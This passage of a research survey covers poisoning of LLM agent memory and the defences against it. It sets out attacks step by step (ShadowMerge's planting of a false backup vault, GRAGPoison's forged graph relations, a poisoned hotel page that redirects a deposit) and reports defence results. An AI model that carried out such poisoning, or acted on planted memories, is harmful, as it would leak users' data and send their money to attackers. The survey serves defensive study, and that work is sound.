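Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's results depend on a nearly empty memory. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with no earlier records and then with six. Four of the six were general medical questions, and two were correct answers about the victim patient.

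| Earlier records | Attack requests | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six legitimate records already in the store nearly stopped the attack. Doubling the attacker's requests didn't restore its success, but increasing the number of records the agent retrieves from three to ten did. Much of the improvement in the attack's success may be due to the small store, because an agent that retrieves ten records gets all six earlier records and all four planted ones. In a store of thousands, the same change would matter less.

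Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records, but this goes further than their evidence. They tested one pair of patients and one question. Their attacker sent at most four requests, while MINJA used 15 questions in several versions each. Their agent also compared requests letter by letter instead of by embedding.

The other experiments had mixed results. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, MINJA's attack rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it barely changed in the shop. They suggest that MIMIC-III's questions are short and similar from one patient to the next, so other patients' records compete with the planted ones. AgentPoison enlarged EHRAgent's memory from four records to 700 because nearly every attack it tried worked on the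 smaller store, and its trigger still filled the results at least 96% of the time. MemPoison's single entry still ranked first among 7,000.

The size of the store alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed. As with PoisonedRAG, a planted record only has to outrank the legitimate records closest to the question. A patient with two years of correct queries on file has some protection against MINJA, while one admitted this morning has almost none. Neither has much protection against an attack that steers the search with a trigger.

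### A-MemGuard: comparing the reasoning

An agent can check retrieved records against each other if legitimate records outnumber planted ones among the results. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) has the model work out separately what each retrieved record implies for the current request. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, scores how far each chain departs from the rest, and discards any record whose score exceeds a threshold. It saves the rejected reasoning as "lessons" in a second memory, which it consults before acting.

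A rule to put urgent-looking emails first sounds sensible on its own, and a filter would pass it. But when the agent gets a phishing email, the rule leads to a different action from the agent's other records, and comparing those actions can catch the discrepancy.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut the success of direct attacks on EHRAgent by more than 97% and the success of indirect attacks, where the agent writes the bad record itself, by more than 60%. The second figure matters more for a shared agent, because any user can attempt an indirect attack.

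A-MemGuard assumes that most stored records are benign, but its result depends on the few that the agent retrieves. If one of four retrieved records comes from MINJA, comparison with the three benign ones can expose it. If three of the four come from MINJA, the benign record is the outlier, and A-MemGuard would discard it and store its reasoning as a mistake to avoid. In the MemoryGraft test, the agent retrieved four records per request on average and nearly two were planted, which leaves no dependable majority.

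*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, describes an attack that exploits this by flooding the store with forged records that agree with one another. According to the paper, A-MemGuard copes with low-volume attacks such as MemoryGraft but fails against the flood. Counting accounts instead of records would help if the flood came from one user. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that when an attacker has several accounts, the signs of coordination are in the records' metadata, which existing defences don't examine.

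Comparison also requires more than one record. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of how agents form memories, had to skip the check in its adapted version of A-MemGuard whenever there was only one. An attacker could therefore look for a task that nobody else has asked about. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that the approach doesn't apply to saved facts, which contain no reasoning to compare. A legitimate record of a new and better procedure also differs from the old ones, so an agent with this defence might be slow to improve.

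### Whose tasks, which successes and for how long

MINJA works because one user's tasks become another user's examples. Developers pool these records because a new user's agent would otherwise start with no examples. But pooling also exposes one user's data to others, which alone may rule it out in a hospital or bank. Keeping memory private by default, with a smaller shared collection that somebody reviews, preserves much of the benefit. Removing names and numbers from shared records would break MINJA's link between two patients, but a MemoryGraft shortcut would still work because the harm is in the method the record describes. Private memory can also be attacked. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can take over an account, and a poisoned document can reach a user's own agent without an account takeover.

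Agents that save only successful tasks still need a reliable way to judge success. RAP saves a shopping task when the user is satisfied, but MINJA succeeded against it, presumably because the satisfied user was the attacker. Using a model as the judge is no safer. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave each proposed record a trust score, based partly on a model's assessment. The filter rejected all 23 candidates with GPT-4o-mini, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash it accepted 82, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned.

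A better test checks for the specific error that could occur. If the request names one patient and the agent's database query names another, ordinary software can reject both the query and the record. For a data-analysis task, success should mean that the required checks ran, and the agent writing "validated" in its own account doesn't prove that they did. No such test covers every task, so unverified records should probably stay out of the shared collection.

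The result of a check is also worth keeping. *MemGuard* (2026), a system unrelated to A-MemGuard, stores the verifier's verdict and confidence with each record and later uses them to rank, merge or retire the record. It outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and filtering once at the start accounted for only part of the gain. The gains were in completed tasks, not in resistance to attack, but they suggest that keeping the verdicts needn't make an agent less useful.

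Deleting records by age offers limited protection. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a record shortly before the victim's request. In a memory that forgets, MemPoison still succeeded 90% of the time after 40 rounds of ordinary conversation. Age limits would also delete the old, correct records that crowded out the attack in Sunil and colleagues' experiment. It makes more sense to retire a record when something it relied on changes, such as a database table, a company procedure or the operator's trust in the account that produced it.

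## Memory kept as a graph: ShadowMerge

The stores covered so far return pieces of text that resemble a query. This works badly when an answer combines facts from several pieces, because some of them may not resemble the query. Graph memory instead stores entities, such as people and machines, and the relations between them.

Suppose that a company's employees share an agent, and two of them write "The payroll server sends its backups to Vault A" and "Leila looks after payroll-srv". A language model extracts one relation from each sentence. The memory software works out that "payroll-srv" and "the payroll server" are the same machine and merges them into one entity:

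| Entity | Relation | Entity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll server | sends backups to | Vault A |
| Payroll server | maintained by | Leila |

When someone asks who can restore last night's payroll backup, the software finds the payroll server and returns the relations around it. The agent can then answer that the backup is in Vault A and that Leila is the person to ask. A similarity search might have missed the sentence about Leila, which doesn't mention backups.

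The software also merges relation names, so "stores backups in" becomes "sends backups to". This keeps the graph tidy, but it can also put a stranger's claim right beside the true one.

### A second vault for the payroll server

ShadowMerge, an attack by Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, relies on this merging. The attacker has an ordinary account with an agent whose users share one graph, and can't see or edit the graph directly. If the true relation is (a, r⁺, v⁺), the attacker wants the software to store

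(a, r⁻, v⁻), where r⁻ is equivalent to r⁺ and v⁻ ≠ v⁺

Here a is the anchor, the entity that both relations describe. In the example, a is the payroll server, v⁺ is Vault A and v⁻ is Vault B, which the attacker controls. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a question that colleagues are likely to ask, such as where to send tonight's payroll backup, and the false answer.
2. They choose the anchor from the entities in that question. To find the one that future questions are most likely to reach, they run similar public questions through a stand-in search system.
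3. They choose a relation name that the software will probably merge with the true one, based on public text about the subject.
4. A language model phrases the relation as an ordinary message. A search program then adjusts the wording so that the relation should survive extraction and rank high for the target question.
5. The attacker sends the message, and the software attaches Vault B to the payroll server.
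6. A colleague asks the question. The search can return both vaults, and the model has to choose between them.

Preparing the message cost about half a US cent.

Luo and colleagues tested this on agents that used Mem0's graph memory, with GPT-5.5 both extracting relations and answering. They ran 113 attacks, each followed by five related questions. The end-to-end rates in the table apply only when somebody asks a related question.

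| Attack | Medical questions | Shopping | Tool use | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain false claim | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 29.3% |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The baseline attacks ran under unusual conditions. MINJA normally shortens its requests over many rounds, but here it had one message. GRAGPoison, from *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), normally plants documents, but here it had four messages. The comparison is better evidence that these attacks don't transfer easily to new settings than that they are weak.

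On average, ShadowMerge's relation reached the right part of the graph in 95.8% of cases and the prompt in 94.8%. Once it was in the prompt, the model nearly always followed it. The relation usually came first in the retrieved context, which probably helped, and the agents' instructions told them to use relevant evidence from memory.

The memories were also small, each with 20 unrelated interactions and one legitimate interaction about the anchor before the attack. Doubling the unrelated interactions to 40 left the success rate at 90%, but the researchers didn't test an anchor with dozens of legitimate relations. On Graphiti, ShadowMerge succeeded in 80% of a smaller set of tool-use tests, compared with 92% on Mem0. The rate was lower because Graphiti didn't attach some relations to the intended anchor.

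Rewriting the attacker's message before storage left the attack's overall success rate at 91.3%, since a good paraphrase still links the payroll server to Vault B. Luo and colleagues suggest checking who may change a relation and whether a new value conflicts with an old one, but they didn't test either idea.

According to Mem0's release notes, version 2.0 of its open-source package replaced graph memory with a simpler way of matching entities, and Mem0 now offers graph memory only through its hosted service. The 93.8% figure may therefore not apply to a current installation.

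### Graphs built from documents

GraphRAG builds its graph from a document collection instead of conversations. It also groups closely connected entities into communities and writes a summary of each. An attacker who can add documents can poison this graph without talking to the agent.

Liang and colleagues first tried PoisonedRAG, the attack on plain document collections, and then GRAGPoison, which they designed for graphs. The table shows the share of target questions that got a wrong answer.

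| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Building a graph weakened ordinary poisoning by 11 to 31 percentage points. The model that extracts relations may drop the false claim, or correct it if genuine text appears beside it. GraphRAG also favours entities with many connections, and an entity that appears only in a planted passage has few of them. *KEPo* (2026) similarly finds that ordinary poisoned text tends to form isolated, low-ranking clusters in the graph.

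GRAGPoison recovered nearly all of that loss by attacking relations instead of answers. Three questions depend on the relation between the payroll server and Vault A: who can restore the payroll backup, which country it is in, and how long the company keeps it. If the attacker replaces Vault A with Vault B, all three answers can change.

To find such relations, the attacker has a language model work out the reasoning steps behind each target question. A program then picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside and repeats until every question is covered. With GPT-4o writing the text, each planted relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. If the target questions have no relations in common, the attacker needs a separate one for each question.

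The attacker also invents a few entities and connects them to both the payroll server and Vault B, which makes Vault B look better established. Adding three of these connections raised the success rate by 40 to 60 points. The planted text presents the false relation as a recent change and gives a date and a reason. Leaving out the date lowered the success rate by 18 points on average, more than leaving out any other part of this story.

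An attacker may not need to add documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes an attack that changed the wording of less than 0.05% of the existing text. These edits broke up the graph and cut the system's accuracy from 95% to 50%.

Most of the defences that Liang and colleagues tested had little effect. Rephrasing the user's question lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most three percentage points, because the new wording leads to the same entities. Adding a trust score to every passage lowered it much more, from 89.2% to 45.7% on general-knowledge questions, but this test assumed that the operator already knew which sources were questionable.

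### One entity, several sources

Access is harder to control in a graph than in a document collection, where the operator can give each document, such as a payroll manual, one owner and one list of permitted readers. A graph's node for the payroll server may combine information from the manual, a contractor's ticket and a chat message, which can all have different permissions. Applying the strictest permissions to the whole node would hide the server from people who are allowed to know about it, while applying the loosest would disclose information from the manual to people who aren't allowed to read it.

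Merged entities can leak data even without an attacker. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, studied systems that first run a vector search and then follow the entities in the results through a graph. The vector search returned only permitted text, but the graph search didn't check permissions again. If two customers use the same supplier, the search can go from one customer's document to the supplier and on to the other customer's incident report.

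This put unauthorized material into the context for 95% of queries on an invented company's documents, which Thornton had designed to share some entities. The rate was about 70% for the Enron emails, with departments treated as tenants, and 8.5% for company filings, which had fewer entities in common.

Checking permissions at every step through the graph eliminated the leaks with negligible delay, but the check depends on correct labels. Thornton found that it still worked with up to 5% of the labels wrong, while the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes such defences as vulnerable when 5% to 10% are wrong.

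Labels therefore belong on each relation. If two documents independently support the same relation, anyone who may read either document can see it. But a community summary may blend both documents, so a reader needs permission for everything that went into it. Labeling each relation adds data to store and keep current. Deletion is also harder, because removing one source doesn't remove a relation that another source supports. Zep, the company behind Graphiti, says that deleting a message or record removes only the data derived from that item alone.

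### When every retrieved fact is genuine

An attack that changes which facts the search selects can go undetected even when the retrieved facts are perfectly labelled. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on HippoRAG2 in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. HippoRAG2 scores the entities in a question, spreads those scores along the entities' connections, and puts the records that collect the highest scores into the prompt.

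An attacker can divert some of that score by connecting the question's entities to an irrelevant but genuine record. If each new connection has weight W, the extra score that reaches the record is approximately

κ = (1 − α) Σ π(s) · W / (W + str(s))

The sum runs over the question's entities s. π(s) is an entity's score, str(s) is the total weight of its existing connections, and α is the probability that the spreading process restarts at each step (0.5 in HippoRAG2). In one example, the wrong record scored 0.00076 too low to reach the top five. Adding five connections of weight 1 raised its score by about 0.00079, which put it in the top five.

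Adding six connections changed which records HippoRAG2 retrieved for up to half of the queries it answered through its graph. Checking who wrote the retrieved records does not reveal the attack, because the attacker wrote none of them.

A stricter check that also drops records near the attacker's connections makes things worse. The attacker decides where those connections end, so the check throws out the victim's own records. In a test on long two-person conversations, the correct record stayed in the top five for 50% of attacked questions without a defence, but only 17% with this check.

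Fei and colleagues propose counting a connection only if it touches a record by the person who added the connection. This raised the figure to 59%, about the same as without an attack, and increased response time by at most 3.2%. It didn't reduce recall in that test, but it lowered recall by up to 3.2 percentage points in another test where questions depended heavily on the other person's contributions. Refusing all of those contributions lowered recall by 17.9 points. An attacker can still attach thousands of their own records to the question's entities and crowd out the other records. The researchers calculate that this could affect up to 9.7% of questions.

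### Deciding between Vault A and Vault B

The simplest rule is to keep both relations. Mem0 now does this with its stored facts. According to its *Open Source* migration guide, the new version adds memories but never updates or deletes them while processing a message. This preserves the true fact, but the model still has to resolve the conflict.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how well models do that with 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. Both memories in the table put the current fact first, but only one also keeps the outdated versions.

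| Memory | Entries | Qwen2.5 14B: no dates | With dates | GLM-4.6: no dates | With dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps every version | 995 | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Keeps only the newest | 464 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

The percentages are the shares of correct answers. Showing dates adds almost no overhead and works nearly as well as deleting old facts. But the newest fact was always true in this test, whereas a planted relation is usually the newest one in the graph, so both methods would favour Vault B.

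Overwriting also requires the software to recognise that two sentences concern the same fact, which is hard when people use short names. A method that matched full names put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later sentences used short names. A wrong match can permanently erase a true fact.

Graphiti avoids that loss by marking an old relation as expired instead of deleting it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that Graphiti records both when a fact was true and when the system stored it, so the agent can still answer where backups went in February. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which the old fact stops being valid when the new one arrives.

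Marking relations as expired helps only if the search uses the marks. Murshed found that Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search did not use the marks. It put the current fact first for 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% when the search ranked valid relations first.

However, respecting the marks lets an attacker hide a fact from the agent by causing it to expire. When Fei and colleagues had one speaker in a conversation contradict the other, a single message expired the targeted fact in 158 of 187 cases. An agent that searched only facts still marked valid then wrongly answered 64% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A-MemGuard, the defence that compares the reasoning from different records, prevented none of these errors.

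The remedy that worked was to ignore an expiry caused by someone the user doesn't trust, which left one wrong answer out of 66. But it also ignores genuine corrections from colleagues unless the operator lists those colleagues as trusted. If Leila's successor moves the backups, other people's agents may keep sending backups to Vault A until somebody updates the list.

That delay seems worth accepting for relations that control payments, access or where data goes. The memory can store Vault B as a proposed change and keep using Vault A until an authorized person confirms the change. Some newer designs would help that person decide. *SodaMem* (2026), for example, links each fact to the passage it came from and to any facts it contradicts or replaces. For relations that can have several true values, such as the projects Leila works on, the software shouldn't treat a new value as a conflict.

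## Keeping track of where a memory came from: signed origin and lineage

Anyone deciding between Vault A and Vault B needs to know who proposed the change, and an agent's own summaries can erase that information. Suppose Maya asks her company's assistant to compare hotels for a conference:

1. A web page about the Harbour Hotel falsely states that deposits now go to a bank account ending in 4471.
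2. The agent reads this page along with Maya's request and a few other websites, and writes a short comparison of the hotels.
3. The software saves the comparison as the agent's own note, without the addresses of the pages. Compaction can have the same effect.
4. Three weeks later, Maya asks the agent to book the Harbour Hotel and pay the deposit. The agent finds its note and sends the money to account 4471.

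By step 4, nothing in the prompt shows that the account number came from a website. Checking who wrote the note wouldn't help, because the agent did write it.

### When a poisoned document looks like a faulty model

Losing a memory's origin also misleads the people who later investigate an attack. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that prepare reports for a company's board and share a ChromaDB store. The attacker, who can only upload documents, adds a false compliance policy that leads the agents to put customer ID numbers in the reports, against the company's real rules.

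The researchers wrote 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. A classifier trained to detect memory poisoning missed 65 of them at every checkpoint, though it caught all the MINJA and AgentPoison texts in the same test. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agent cited the planted document as its authority and then included the forbidden data.

They then ran an automated tool for diagnosing agent failures on 64 harmful cases. One of the tool's three methods attributed every failure to the model. The paper's abstract presents this as the result of "the attribution system" as a whole, but it comes from that one method. A company that relied on this diagnosis might retrain the model and leave the document in the store, and the leak would return.

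Ahad and colleagues also prove that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs, so an investigator can't determine the cause from the logs alone. But the investigator can also search the memory store, and any policy the agent cites in its reasoning is a good place to start. The researchers' tracing test identified the responsible document 87.5% of the time, with no false alarms.

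Labels that mark a document as untrusted help only if they outlast the session. FIDES, an earlier defence, tracks such labels while an agent works. In 101 of 110 tests, the label was gone when a later session retrieved the document, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Keeping the label in the database beside the text blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. Storing the label is enough when a document is saved unchanged, but Maya's agent wrote a new text, so the software has to work out which label that text should get.

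### MemLineage: a signature and a list of parents

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes storing each memory with its writer, the time it was written, a trust level and a list of parents. The parents are the entries that the model had in its context when it wrote the new memory, and each has a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new text. The writer signs the whole record with a private key, and the signature stops matching if anyone changes the record. A separate log shows whether someone has altered or removed old records.

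Trust levels run from 0 for trusted sources, such as the user, to 3 for external ones, such as a website. A new entry c gets the worst level among its influential parents:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is a threshold the operator chooses. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the hotel note has two parents, the web page (level 3, weight 0.9) and Maya's request (level 0, weight 0.6). Both weights exceed the threshold, so the note gets level 3.

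The software checks this level just before a sensitive action. When the agent tries to pay account 4471, the software can block the payment, ask Maya, or replace the number with one from a trusted invoice. The agent can still use the same note to tell Maya when breakfast is served.

Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label survives any number of summaries as long as every link in the chain has a weight above τ. The proof is short, and the main difficulty is meeting that condition.

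In MemLineage's scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three attacks, and signatures with lineage stopped all three. The scripts fix the agent's behaviour, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't give a success rate. Further tests with live models used a task much like Maya's, with a summary of an outside document in one session and an email in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the unauthorized email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

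The check looks at each argument of an action separately, which preserves much of the agent's usefulness. A rule that refused any sensitive action when the context contained untrusted text blocked all 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted text. Checking arguments separately let the agent complete nine of them and still kept out all the attacker's values.

### Which inputs shaped the summary?

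MemLineage depends on identifying which parents influenced a summary, which is hard. A paraphrase may share no words with its source. Two pages may contain the same claim, so removing either one leaves the summary unchanged even though both supported it. A page can also influence what the summary leaves out. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem because, as Dash and colleagues observed, it can't reliably distinguish its sources.

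The simplest approach is to record every input in the model's context and give each one a weight of 1. Nobody has to judge how much each input influenced the memory, and the untrusted label survives at any threshold below 1. But this approach marks too much as untrusted. If Maya mentions that she prefers an aisle seat while the hotel page is in the context, the agent's note about her preference is labeled untrusted too.

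The alternative is to have a second model estimate each parent's influence, which could spare the note about the aisle seat but can also lose the label. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that becomes less certain with every summary of a summary. The weight of the k-th link was

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The first link has a weight of 0.9, the third 0.44 and the fifth 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the label is kept after three rounds of summarising but lost after five. A higher threshold therefore makes the system less safe, although it may sound stricter.

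When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted by default. An attacker can exploit this by making a planted page seem less influential, for example by getting the agent to blend it with plenty of trusted text. In one test, an external parent with a weight of 0.2 fell below the threshold of 0.3, and the attack succeeded. The attacker could also try to manipulate the judge, which has to read the planted text. Ouyang and Hou present that text to the judge as quoted data and cut each source to 2,000 characters, but the cut removes any claim that appears later in a long page.

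A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent. It also blocks a payment reminder that Maya saved herself, unless she confirms it again.

MemLineage's main results come from recording every visible input, so they don't show that influence estimates are reliable. Recording every input looks like the better basis for deciding what an agent may do because it doesn't depend on a model's estimate, though it can still fail if the software misses an input. Influence estimates seem more useful to an investigator deciding which of 20 possible sources to read first.

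### TMA-NM: summaries can't raise authority

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to launder an untrusted claim. The agent can summarise it, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant it in several places so that it seems well supported. Louck's system, TMA-NM, ties a memory entry's authority to its origin, so none of these methods can raise that authority.

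The system records each entry's origin when the entry arrives, based on the channel it came through and never on its wording. The system may use text the user typed, but not text from a website, to justify an action. The same restriction applies to anything derived from untrusted text, including the output of a trusted tool that was given such text.

In Maya's case, the hotel note has no more authority than the web page. When the agent proposes the payment, the software traces the account number to an untrusted memory. The payment can go ahead only if Maya approves it or if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, support the number. Her approval can be used only once, for a payment of a stated amount to that account.

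Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach, on a version with three memory slots and up to two sessions. The program found no violation in 3,270 states and also checked that no single step can break the rule. Extending the result to any number of memories and sessions relies partly on a manual argument.

The table gives success rates for attacks on eight models.

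| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The lineage defence in this comparison imitates MemLineage, but it loses the link to the source when the agent summarises, and it then treats the summary as trusted. MemLineage would keep that link if it recorded every visible input, so the 47% doesn't apply when MemLineage is set up that way. TMA-NM's inheritance rule works in much the same way. Louck also tried a lineage defence that refused to act when the link was missing. It stopped the laundered summaries, but 74% of the attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded.

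TMA-NM's zeros are unsurprising, because the tests supply correct origin labels and then apply a fixed rule to them. The measurements of its drawbacks and limits are more useful to an operator. With support from independent sources, the agent completed 96% of legitimate tasks, compared with 77% when Louck removed that option. An attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time.

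The guarantee assumes not only that the labels are correct but also that the software can tell which memory an argument came from. This is easy when the agent copies the account number from a note, but much harder when it assembles the number from fragments on several pages. Louck acknowledges that a disguised value could evade the text matching used in some of the tests.

### PerMIT: an agent that can't read the page

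*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the agent that plans and acts. A second model, the reader, can search untrusted memory but has no tools. It returns a handle, which refers to a piece of text without revealing it, and the agent can pass that handle to a tool.

Maya's booking works differently under this system:

1. The software stores the hotel page as untrusted, along with any summary the reader makes of it.
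2. When Maya asks for the booking, the agent has the reader find the deposit account and receives a handle.
3. The agent puts the handle in the payment request.
4. The software stops the request and displays the exact account number, its source and Maya's original instruction.
5. Maya, or a model acting as verifier, accepts or rejects the number. If she accepts it, the software saves a trusted copy that the agent may read and use for later payments.

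Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or one that somebody approved for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted memories:

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

D is everything the software displayed for approval, together with the decisions, and B is the agent's behaviour. If the displays and decisions match, the behaviour matches too, so untrusted memory can influence the agent only through what the software displays. The researchers checked the single-user core of both proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, for runs of any length, which goes further than Louck's bounded check.

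A proof about a design doesn't guarantee that the code implements it correctly. While testing rival defences, Jiang and colleagues found that one with a supposedly provable policy let four attacks through. Its email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the tool that sent emails checked a different one, which still listed the session as trusted.

PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email later makes the agent send private data to the attacker. No attack succeeded on any of the seven models, whether the simulated user always made the correct approval decision or a language model made the decisions. When every request was approved, which was tested on four of the models, at most 10% of attacks succeeded. Much of the protection therefore came before any approval decision, partly because the reader often returned a clean value or refused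 the attack.

Automated approval rejects some harmless values. The four main models rejected 9% to 14% of them when each acted as verifier for its own agent, and two small verifiers rejected 8% to 32%. With one of the small verifiers, Kimi K2.5's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 91% to 71%.

An approval's reliability depends on how carefully the person checks the request, and in PerMIT the approval also remains valid for later requests. Once Maya accepts account 4471 for payments, the agent can use it again for a different amount or purpose without asking. TMA-NM's single-use approval is safer for payments, but PerMIT's avoids repeated questions about harmless values such as a dentist's phone number.

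PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that after ten users confirm an entry for a tool, others can use it without a check. Suppose that an attacker controls two of the ten accounts and each honest reviewer catches a false entry 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all eight honest reviewers miss it is

0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%

A separate procedure for disputed entries raises the calculated limit to about 0.9% per attempt. In a trial with communities of agents, none of 12 planted entries gained shared status. But all the agents in each community used the same model family, and reviewers with the same model are likely to miss the same things.

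### True and false statements from the same source

The table shows how each system would handle different claims on the hotel's page.

| Claim on the web page | MemLineage | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false account number | Refuses, asks Maya or uses a trusted invoice | Requires two trusted sources or Maya's approval | Shows Maya the number and its source |
| A genuine new account number | Same | Same | Same |
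| A false claim that the hotel has no lift | The agent can repeat it | The agent can repeat it, with its source | The agent can't read it until someone approves it |

None of the three systems distinguishes the false account number from the genuine one, because both have the same origin. A signature proves who wrote a record, but that person can be wrong. If Maya types an account number from a convincing phishing email, all three treat it as hers. PerMIT would mark the number as untrusted if she pasted it, but not if she typed it.

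False statements that only affect answers are even harder to stop. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 of them in long chat histories, three for each of 120 questions. They were ordinary sentences with no instructions, such as one saying that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. They made up only 1.2% of the memories, but the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

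Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs, makes the memory system in these tests. The system's four-stage filter caught 83% of injected instructions in a separate benchmark but none of the 360 false statements. A better filter would probably not help much, because nothing in the sentence about playlists shows that the number is wrong.

The system also ranked memories partly by source, with a score of

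wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + other terms

Trust was 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, a trusted memory outranks an untrusted one only when the untrusted one's lead in similarity is smaller than 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ, which is 0.175 with the default weights (wₛ = 0.60, wₜ = 0.15). The planted statements led by 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions, so the ranking had no measurable effect.

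Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moves the limit to 0.544. The next table applies both settings to invented similarity scores for a question about the Harbour Hotel.

| Memory | Similarity | Trust | Default score | Score with more weight on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted web page | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Maya's correct note | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
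| Honest web page | 0.92 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Maya's note about another hotel | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Giving trust more weight moves Maya's correct note above the planted page in the ranking, but it also moves her note about another hotel above the honest page. In Karunanidhi's tests, this setting raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%. The same setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4% when nobody had planted anything but the correct evidence came from untrusted sources. The search retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. An attacker could therefore hide a true fact by getting the system to label its source as untrusted.

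Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for this kind of score. The tests covered only two weights and one embedding model, so a weight between them might do better, at least where honest evidence is much more similar to the question than the trusted memories around it are.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. The limit would keep some honest evidence among the retrieved memories, but it would have to be low. The search returned 15 memories per question, three of them planted, so a limit of three would have let in all the planted ones.

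For Maya, checking the account number in the payment works better than penalizing everything on the web page, including the breakfast times. The check doesn't catch the false claim that the hotel has no lift, but if the agent names the website in its answer, Maya can decide whether to call the hotel.

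## Correcting, deleting and rolling back memories: LinEra and the deletion tests

Suppose Maya does call the hotel, learns that account 4471 isn't theirs, and gets a new phone number for them. She also wants the agent to forget a message in which she mentioned an upcoming knee operation. These three changes to stored data have different goals.

| Change | Goal | What should stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
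| Correct the phone number | Later answers use the new number | The old number, marked as out of date, if it explains past calls |
| Delete the message about the operation | Nobody can recover it, even from a backup | Maya's other memories |
| Clean up after the false account number | Nothing planted, or derived from it, affects the agent | Legitimate memories, and a restricted copy of the planted text for investigators |

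A method that suits one goal can fail at another. Marking an entry as expired, as Graphiti does, works for the phone number but leaves the entry about the operation readable. Erasing the hotel page immediately would protect the agent but destroy evidence of the attack.

### Where copies survive

By the time Maya asks, her message may have contributed to a saved fact, a weekly summary, a graph edge between her and a clinic, and a booking skill that requests a room near the lift. Each of these may have its own embedding. Lin and colleagues say an operator also has to check unfinished plans and cached working state. Last night's backup may contain all of it.

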